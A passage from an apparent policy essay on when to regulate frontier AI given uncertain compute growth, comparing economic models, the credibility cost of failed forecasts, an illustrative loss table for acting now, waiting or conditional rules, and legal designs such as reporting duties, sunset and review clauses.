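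These timescales are sensitive to the model's assumptions. The model values permanent damage at the first year's damage divided by the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage is valued at 71 times the first year's damage in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one. The effect of growth can also reverse, since Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output.

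They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans rejects this, as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains. If harms such as misinformation and job losses become visible only in real use, society learns nothing by delaying, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the knowledge sooner. His conclusion depends on being able to withdraw the technology, which a company can do with a chatbot on its own servers but not with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

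The disagreement is therefore about where harms appear and whether people can undo them, and knowing how fast compute grows doesn't resolve either question. In both models, companies decide when to deploy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies bear only part of the damage and so adopt too quickly, which a tax or a temporary ban in the riskiest sectors could correct. A government that postpones all rules while companies keep deploying gives up the option that makes waiting valuable in their model.

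### The cost of a failed forecast

People who argue for early action usually rely on a forecast, and they lose credibility if it fails. Leicht warns of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. If progress stalls after advocates have predicted rapidly rising risks, policymakers may distrust both the advocates and their proposals. He later argued in *Powerless Predictions* that this had begun to happen because exaggerated claims about near-term harm had damaged safety advocates' credibility. He also thinks imprecise compute thresholds contributed to the veto of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill.

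A possible example is AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI reaches human level in 2027. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily after one of the scenario's creators moved the date back. One official's anger is weak evidence of a lasting effect on policy, and Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start.

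Forecasts of slow progress have failed too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that in 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049, but by 2023 they expected it in 2033. It also reports that leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI won gold that July. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that on the day Ge and colleagues released their paper suggesting a plateau, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

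One response is to choose policies that do not depend on dates. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post by the leader of PauseAI US, argues that a policy is too fragile if every small change in the forecast affects it. The post favours an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. A pause avoids the need for a forecast, but society bears all of its drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be decades away.

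In 2024, Leicht told advocates to hedge their predictions and help regulators build expertise. In *Powerless Predictions*, he instead wants each organisation to bet on one particular future, so that someone is ready when an event briefly makes new laws possible. A government with a single law cannot spread its bets the way several organisations can.

### Three policies under three growth rates

A small example shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a rule becomes necessary when the largest training run reaches 125 times today's level, and making the rule takes three years. The government can choose between three policies:

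- **Act now:** work starts today and the rule applies from year 3.
- **Wait:** the government watches for two years and starts work only if compute is still growing, so any rule applies from year 5.
- **Conditional rule:** work starts today, but the duties apply only once a training run reaches 125 times today's level.

Distinguishing fivefold growth from 2.5-fold growth in noisy data takes roughly two years. The losses used here are illustrative and counted over eight years. Each year in which a rule applies before it is necessary adds 1 unit of loss, and each year in which it is necessary but missing adds 4. A rule written today adds 1 extra unit if it takes effect, because its drafters lack the next two years of evidence. The conditional rule adds another 0.5 for the measurements it needs.

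Compute reaches the critical level after 3 years if it grows 5x a year and after 5.3 years if it grows 2.5x. If compute stays at today's level, the rule never becomes necessary.

| Policy | 5x holds | Falls to 2.5x | Plateaus | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 3.3 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Wait | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Conditional rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Acting now leads to the smallest loss if fivefold growth continues, while waiting does so in the two slower scenarios. The conditional rule is not the best choice in any single scenario, but it avoids the large losses. If the two slower scenarios are equally likely, the rule has the lowest expected loss when the chance of continued fivefold growth is between 12% and 88%. Waiting is better below 12%, and acting now is better above 88%.

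Whether to wait also depends on how harmful delay is compared with an unnecessary rule. If all three scenarios are equally likely, waiting is better than the conditional rule only if a year without a necessary rule does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a year with an unnecessary one.

The ranking depends most on knowing when the rule becomes necessary. If the danger starts at 12.5 times today's compute but the government sets its trigger at 125 times, the average costs become 4.9 for acting now, 6.4 for the conditional rule and 7.6 for waiting. Acting now becomes the best choice because the conditional rule is still inactive when the danger begins. A government can reasonably use a conditional rule if it is confident about which measurement signals danger, even if it knows little about future growth. Without that confidence, it has a better case for acting now, provided that late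 action costs much more than early action.

### Rules that depend less on the forecast

Reporting duties require the least foresight. Developers tell the government about their models and safety incidents, so officials learn from real use, as Gans recommends, without guessing which harms will appear. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring incident reports. To be useful, such duties need a clear definition of who must report, penalties for false reports and staff who can check them. Confidential reports of training compute would also show regulators whether growth has slowed since Grok 4, which public data cannot show.

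A conditional rule needs a measurement that tracks the danger, that outsiders can verify and that developers cannot easily avoid. Existing compute thresholds are simple examples. In the example above, if the trigger had a 30% chance of activating two years late, the conditional rule would lose its advantage over waiting. A law can reduce the risk of a late trigger by using several triggers, such as a compute level, a capability test result or a serious incident, and applying its duties when any one of them is met.

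The law also has to be in force when its trigger is met. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI a month before the first known model crossed the order's main threshold.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary's power to suspend development would depend on a judgement about imminent risk. Such a judgement can cover dangers that nobody had planned to measure, but companies can dispute it more easily than a number. Accounts differ on who would face the bill's ordinary duties. WLRN describes audits based on a company's revenue and resources, while Saxena describes obligations based on what a system can do.

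A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose the government in the example acts now, but the rule expires after two years in force unless it is about to become necessary. The cost under a plateau would fall from 6 to 3, and the average cost from 3.4 to 2.4, below the average cost of waiting. But a necessary rule will lapse if the legislature doesn't renew it in time.

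Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses a sunset clause to limit deregulation instead. It would override state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress extends the period. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, whereas a safety rule with a sunset clause would lapse. Legislators who expect deadlock should therefore decide which outcome they want by default.

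A review clause allows a rule to be updated without making it expire automatically, but someone must have the power to act on the review's findings. The European Commission can change its compute threshold itself. California's annual review can only produce recommendations, so the threshold may be corrected slowly even if the review is prompt. California's legislature could instead let the state's technology department adjust the threshold within fixed limits and reserve larger changes for itself.
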